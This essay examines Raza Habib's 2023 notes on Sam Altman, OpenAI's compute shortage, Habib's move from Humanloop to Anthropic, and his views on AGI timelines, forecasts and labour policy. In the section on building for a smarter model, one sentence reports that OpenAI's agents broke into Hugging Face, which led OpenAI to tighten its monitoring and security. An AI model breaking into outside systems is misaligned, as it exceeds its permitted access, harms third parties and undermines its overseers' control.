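The dispute over Cursor, a popular coding tool that uses OpenAI's models, is a weaker example because competition may have had nothing to do with it. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it meant to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI later reversed the decision, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The episode still shows how much a company can depend on a supplier that is also a rival.

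Altman was describing a plan in 2023, and OpenAI was free to change it, so none of this shows that he was insincere. A developer who treated the plan as a commitment was taking a risk, because nothing in the notes suggests that it was in anyone's contract.

### Regulation and open source

Habib reported that Altman wanted future models regulated, but thought that existing ones weren't dangerous and that regulating or banning them would be a big mistake. This fits what Altman said in public that month. In Paris he said that licensing frameworks and safety standards made "total sense". He also said that nobody could stop smaller, weaker models from spreading, and he thought that was fine. VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* (2023) reports that he proposed an international regulator but worried that the EU's AI Act, as then drafted, might stifle innovation.

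Altman's position depended on a distinction between present and future models, but the future models of 2023 were on sale by 2025. In May 2025 he told a US Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Two years earlier, he had proposed to the Senate an agency to license the most capable models. Licensing a developer isn't quite the same as approving each release, but this was still a large shift towards lighter regulation. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk under its own safety rules, as a precaution, which made it harder for him to argue that the models of 2025 weren't dangerous either.

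Altman reportedly said OpenAI was considering releasing GPT-3 for anyone to download and run, but hadn't done so partly because he doubted that many people or companies could host such a model. That was a fair point about GPT-3. Its 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it needs at least five of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that companies were using at the time.

But Altman had already proposed a way around this problem. In October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduced an extract. Altman wanted to do this before Stability, a rival AI company, did. He thought it would discourage others from publishing models of similar power and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Hosting difficulties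 can't explain why OpenAI didn't release this smaller model. The email also shows a commercial motive that isn't in Habib's notes, though Altman may have had other reasons to favour open source.

OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, nearly three years after the email. The smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger one has 117 billion weights, fewer than GPT-3, but is far more capable.

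### Scaling, and the inference about AGI

Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. If they hold, a developer can train several small models, plot their errors and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text. In April 2023 Altman had said that the era of giant models was ending, and many people took him to mean that size no longer helped. According to Habib, Altman told the developers that this was a misreading and that OpenAI's internal data showed performance still improving with size. But OpenAI had made its models millions of times bigger in a few years, he said, and couldn't keep up that pace.

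"Millions" is more plausible as a claim about the computation used in training, which rises with both the amount of data and the size of the model. It can't refer to the number of weights, because GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT, and a million times as many would be 117 trillion.

Habib wrote that models would probably double or triple in size each year. Kahn took this to mean that future models would be only two or three times bigger than GPT-4. On Habib's wording, a model would be about 11 times the size of GPT-4 after three and a half years of doubling, or about 47 times after the same period of tripling. OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of its main models, so outsiders can't tell which reading is closer. Size has also become a poorer guide to progress. Since its o1 model in September 2024, OpenAI has improved its models a lot by training them to reason for longer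 before they answer, a method Habib's notes don't mention.

The post ends with a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Habib wrote that the continued success of scaling was "strongly suggestive of shorter timelines". He didn't attribute this to Altman, and it reads as his own inference. He based it on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that researchers may already have most of the pieces needed for AGI and that most of the remaining work is to make models and datasets bigger. He argued that AGI would probably be much further off if scaling had stopped working.

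That is sound as a comparison, because someone who had believed the reports that scaling was over should have expected AGI sooner after learning that they were wrong. But scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text. They don't specify what error rate would amount to AGI, so they can't be used to predict when it will arrive. The slower growth that Altman reportedly described is also a reason to expect AGI later. At a doubling each year, a thousandfold increase takes ten years, and at a tripling, a little over six. Habib's argument depended on the scaling hypothesis as well as the scaling laws, but the evidence he reported was only about the laws. Later progress has been fast enough to support the general direction of his prediction, and he has since given more specific views on AGI.

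### Is OpenAI still short of chips?

OpenAI has far more computing power than it had when Habib met Altman. In a 2026 memo to investors, reported by Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Its electrical capacity grew more than ninefold in those two years, and newer chips also do more work with the same power.

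Demand for computing power grew too. In July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected a severe industry-wide shortage for the foreseeable future. According to CFi.CN's *OpenAI总裁预测AI算力短缺将长期持续* (2026), he said OpenAI repeatedly expands, expects spare capacity, and then finds that new models and uses have taken it up. In September the New York Times reported that OpenAI still felt very short of computing power and expected to spend about $750 billion on it by 2030 (relayed by Bao and Zhang in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*). Later that month, Albergotti's *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (2026) linked the company's new prices to the cost of running always-on assistants.

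Some of this evidence comes from OpenAI executives, who have a reason to stress the shortage because they are raising money to buy computing power. But executives at other companies have described a shortage too. Google's finance chief said the company would have to rent capacity from others even though it is building its own data centres, and Nvidia's chief executive said supply could meet only about 70% of demand. The shortage also has more causes than it did in 2023. A company that can get chips may still have to wait for electricity, land or a building to put them in.

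OpenAI's sales have slowed since then. Huxiu reported that the company's annualised revenue had stayed at around $50 billion for two months by the end of November 2026, nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. Weaker sales may free some chips from serving customers, but OpenAI can use those to train new models. It is probably still short of computing power, although there is less evidence of this for December than for September.

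## Why did Habib join Anthropic, and what does he say about AGI, risk and policy?

In July 2025 Humanloop told its clients that it would shut its platform because it had entered "a process to be acquired", according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*. In a notice of 13 August, Humanloop (2025) gave clients until 8 September to export their data before it became permanently inaccessible. Some clients' applications fetched their prompts from Humanloop whenever they ran, so those clients had a few weeks to move part of a working product.

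Habib, Hayes, Burgess and about a dozen engineers and researchers joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mind the Product's *Anthropic buys Humanloop talent, spending on data centres to reach $3 trillion* reported that the terms were secret.

Accounts differ on whether the deal was an acquisition. Humanloop's notice begins "Following our acquisition", and Y Combinator's *Humanloop* page lists the company as acquired, but Anthropic confirmed that it had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property. Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, used the trade term "acqui-hired", meaning that a company hires a startup's team without taking the rest of the business. Such deals sometimes include a payment to the startup's investors, so both descriptions could be fair, but outsiders can't check whether this one did.

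One critic wrote on LinkedIn that investors in such startups "now own an empty shell". BusinessCloud quoted him but found no sign that Humanloop's investors were unhappy. A partner at Albion, which had backed Humanloop, congratulated the founders.

### Leaving a neutral tool for a model maker

While he ran Humanloop, Habib told Alation that companies like OpenAI would struggle to build good tools for evals and prompts. Most of his customers wanted to use several companies' models and were reluctant to commit to a platform that tied them to one. He thought the model makers benefited from independent toolmakers, and he called the two more complementary than competitive.

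Then Habib joined a model maker and the independent tool closed. The deal doesn't contradict his argument, which was about what customers want, though it looks like a reversal. A tool for choosing between Claude and its rivals is less trustworthy once Anthropic owns it, so Anthropic had little reason to keep it running. OpenAI later decided to close its own eval and prompt services, which also fits his argument. Humanloop's neutrality protected customers from depending on one supplier, but his argument didn't address the possibility that a supplier would hire the people who ran the company.

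Habib wrote on LinkedIn that the people he had met at Anthropic were talented, "high-trust and conscious of the stakes at play". Humanloop said in its announcement that AI progress was accelerating and that Anthropic was the best place to increase the team's impact. Neither mentioned money, but Humanloop had raised under $8 million in five years and was competing with much richer companies, so commercial reasons may have played a part too.

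He gave a fuller answer in an interview for Onward, the podcast of the property investment company Fundrise. He said he had "fought [his] way to be here" because he expects AI to transform society, and he can't think of more important work than securing the benefits and reducing the risks. Little of what he has done at Anthropic is public. He told Onward he was working on a product he hoped to discuss soon, and the only talk in AI Engineer's profile of him dates from 2024.

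### How his views changed

Habib was already worried about AI in March 2023, two months before the London meeting with Altman. In Y Combinator's *The REAL Potential of Generative AI* (2023), he called the technology "an ethical minefield" and said people needed to do more work on safety as models became more capable. He mentioned biases in the models, social disruption and AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that AI could kill everyone, which he neither endorsed nor dismissed.

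Habib recalled that the median estimate for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2040. He said some people thought 2030 was plausible, though they would also admit some chance that it was centuries away. He repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if you knew aliens would land in 50 years, you wouldn't do nothing. Habib was trying to run Humanloop as if he believed this, and said he found it very hard to take in.

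The Onward interview, Fundrise's *Will AI do your job?*, came out on 25 March 2026. Habib probably recorded it some weeks earlier, since he described Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as Anthropic's latest release. The host, Ben Miller, Fundrise's chief executive and a former Humanloop customer, was friendly to Habib's views. Habib stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

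By then he was much more confident. He had started his doctorate as a sceptic and kept predicting that some ability was years away, only to see a neural network acquire it. He raised his estimate again after Opus 4.5. Willison (2026), an independent developer, also called that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 an inflection point for coding, so enthusiasm for Opus 4.5 wasn't limited to Anthropic's employees.

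The risks he discussed had also changed. In 2026 he talked at length about lost jobs, concentrated wealth and lost political power, but said almost nothing about an AI system escaping human control. He still spoke of "genuine, very real risk" without explaining what he meant.

### What would count as AGI?

Habib told Miller that AGI has no accepted definition and has become "a bit of a marketing term". He likes how Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines intelligence: an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide variety of environments. But that definition describes a scale, without a point at which AGI begins. Habib would rather list economically valuable tasks and measure whether AI can do them.

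He suggested basing a test for AGI on an idea from learning theory. Nobody can prove that a learning algorithm will be right about everything, so theorists prove that it is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is no higher than ε. A similar test would measure how often the AI does better than a person on a large set of tasks, perhaps everything people do at a computer.

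If ε and δ are both 5%, an AI that won on 59 out of 59 randomly drawn tasks would pass, because a system that wins only 95% of the time would win all 59 less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Agreeing on the tasks is harder. If every task has equal weight, renaming a file counts as much as designing a database. Whether the AI is "better than a person" also depends on which person it is compared with.

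People were still arguing about the term AGI in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the business professor Ethan Mollick had described Anthropic's newest model as "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

### How likely is it, and what could stop it?

Habib thinks the chance of transformative AI arriving in the next couple of years is high enough that people should prepare for it. He isn't 90% sure that it will, and he sees a "significant probability" that progress will stall. He gave no figure for his own estimate.

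Miller had the impression that the gains from scaling were running out. Habib replied that the returns had always diminished, because error falls as a power law of computing power. To illustrate, suppose every tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by 11%. An error of 3 falls to 2.67 and then to 2.38, so each step takes ten times as much computing power and reduces the error by slightly less. Habib said that a small reduction late in training can bring a large gain in ability. That's a reason for optimism about scaling, but it also makes a model's abilities harder to forecast.

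Miller also asked why progress might stop. Habib said scaling laws are only observed regularities and could break. He thought outside causes were more likely, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan cutting off the supply of chips, or companies being unable to build power supplies and data centres fast enough. Miller, who builds property for a living, thought the published construction schedules were unrealistic.

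### His forecast for the end of 2026

In his one forecast that people can already check, Habib said it was "very plausible" that by the end of 2026 AI could do a senior software engineer's work from start to finish, as well as any top engineer. He also thought there might be early signs of models doing creative work or solving problems on their own. He declined to predict anything for 2027.

AI writes a great deal of software. In June, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* reported that 65% of its product team's code came from its internal agent. Habib had told Miller that some senior engineers at Anthropic hadn't written a line of code in months, though they still read every line the model produced. But the share of code doesn't measure an engineer's other work, such as deciding what to build, noticing when a request is wrong and taking responsibility for the result.

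Evidence on whole tasks is less favourable to the forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. A senior engineer would be expected to fail far less often on a half-day task.

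The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met about 65% of the requirements on average. A research plan that misses a third of its requirements still needs a person to fix it. A few weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tests measure the judgement that a senior job requires, though they don't cover software engineers.

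With less than a month left, AI has not reached the standard Habib described. He only called this plausible, and with success rates doubling in seven months, he may have been wrong by a year or two rather than by decades.

He was much too cautious about original problem-solving. OpenAI has published its AI's solutions to problems in fields from geometry to cryptography that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve for years. Mowshowitz also noted that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

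Habib had expected AI to match engineers before it made discoveries, but in 2026 the reverse happened. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found a milder version of the same pattern in differences between models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but the model did badly at software engineering. One likely reason is that a computer can check a formal proof, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. Much of a senior engineer's work can't be checked this way, because nobody has written down exactly what the customer needs. Habib spent years telling customers how hard it is to write that down.

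### Building for a smarter model

Habib advises companies to imagine getting a model from six months in the future. If they would have to redesign their product to benefit from it, they have built it wrongly.

A company that answers customers' questions about late deliveries could write fixed rules, so that the model only sorts each message into a category and the company's code does the rest. A smarter model would then improve only the sorting, and only slightly. The company could instead let the model look up the order, contact the courier and decide what to offer, within limits on refunds. That version would improve whenever the model does. Habib also recommends charging by usage, because a company that charges a flat fee loses money each time it moves to a more expensive model.

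This is in tension with what he told Alation, which was to start with the simplest system and usually not with a complicated agent. The two are compatible if the first version gives the model one or two decisions and the company adds more as its evals improve. He also told Miller to put permissions, guardrails and a secure sandbox around the model. The sandbox has to contain the model, and OpenAI spent part of 2026 strengthening its monitoring and security after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

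Habib expects cheaper software to hurt companies that sell it, and he compares the change to the electrification of factories. Little changed when owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came when every machine had its own small motor and owners could rearrange the factory. Habib likens a software company serving thousands of customers to the big motor, and says AI lets each customer build a small tool that suits them. He didn't mention Humanloop, but it sold tools that its customers had always been tempted to build themselves.

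### Should governments act before they are sure?

Habib thinks that within 10 to 20 years machines will do all cognitive work as well as people or better. When Miller asked what his 14-year-old son should train for, Habib suggested professional sport, because nobody wants to watch robots play the Super Bowl, but admitted this wasn't much of an answer.

Habib wants governments to prepare now. He said politicians will look "pretty embarrassed" if they act and AI fizzles out, but the result could be catastrophic if they don't act and AI takes over much of the work people do. He concluded that this asymmetry should motivate at least "some amount of action".

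Whether it does depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that AI transforms the economy soon, G the harm that acting now would prevent compared with acting later, and C the cost of the policy if AI fizzles out. Acting now is worth it if

p × G > (1 − p) × C

At a 50% chance, G only has to be larger than C. At 10% it has to be more than nine times as large, and at 1% more than 99 times. Habib didn't give a value for p, and it can't be worked out from the argument.

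G is also smaller than it first appears, because a government that waits can still act later. Suppose the harm would be 100 if nobody acted, 60 if the government acted now and 65 if it waited two years for better evidence before acting. Acting now would prevent only 5 more than waiting. If p is 30% and C is 4, the expected gain from acting now is 1.5 and the expected cost is 2.8, so the government should wait. If waiting left the harm at 80 instead, the expected gain would be 6, and the government should act now.

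A sceptic can challenge every part of this argument. Habib treated embarrassment as the main harm of a false alarm, but a premature tax on AI companies could also drive investment abroad or protect the largest firms from smaller rivals, and the public might ignore the next warning. Governments can also move quickly when they have to. In 2020 the US government began sending pandemic payments within weeks of passing the law that authorised them.

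And p may be low. Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job* lists several people who doubt that AI will wipe out jobs, including Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, and the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards. According to the host in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, Levie thinks AI gives engineers more to do. Levie sells software and Habib works for an AI company, so each has more of an interest in his own forecast than Edwards has in hers.

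Habib makes a good argument against delay. He says emergency payments are easy compared with taking a share of the profits of the world's richest companies, which will be harder once those companies are even richer. He also recalled Milton Friedman's remark that in a crisis people pick up the ideas that are lying around, so somebody has to work them out beforehand.

This is a better argument for preparation than for the "drastic action" he called for elsewhere in the interview. Collecting better data on jobs, drafting laws that take effect only if unemployment passes a set level, and repairing unemployment insurance would all cost little if AI fell short of expectations. The insurance repairs would also help people in an ordinary recession. Habib accepts part of this, saying that policymakers' scepticism was reasonable and that AI companies must "bring the data". He gave the example of Anthropic's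 Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work. A later Onward episode, Fundrise's *Life after AI*, also favours better labour-market data and policies that governments adjust as they learn.

### Income and power

Many people propose a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, as the answer to mass unemployment. Habib worries that it would leave most people "somewhat powerless". Workers have leverage because employers and governments need them and they can strike. If AI does the work, people lose that leverage, and those who rely on the state for everything may not dare to protest against it.

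Pensioners in many countries live largely on state payments and still have some power, but they can vote, and governments still depend on the taxes of people who work. Habib is worried about a world where governments no longer depend on those taxes. His objection would then also apply to other kinds of redistribution, such as giving citizens shares in an AI company instead of a monthly payment, because they would still need the state to protect those shares. Ownership is probably harder to take away than a benefit, but it doesn't restore the power to withhold labour.

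Habib nevertheless wants AI companies' wealth to go to the rest of society, and said taking equity was one possible way to do this. Miller had imagined an AI company giving shares to every American child. Habib mentioned that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth and that the company matches employees' donations of stock, but said this was "nowhere near enough".

Miller asked Habib for his top three proposals. Habib said he didn't have any and was talking to policy experts to learn more. For now he thinks he is most useful explaining to politicians how fast the technology is moving.
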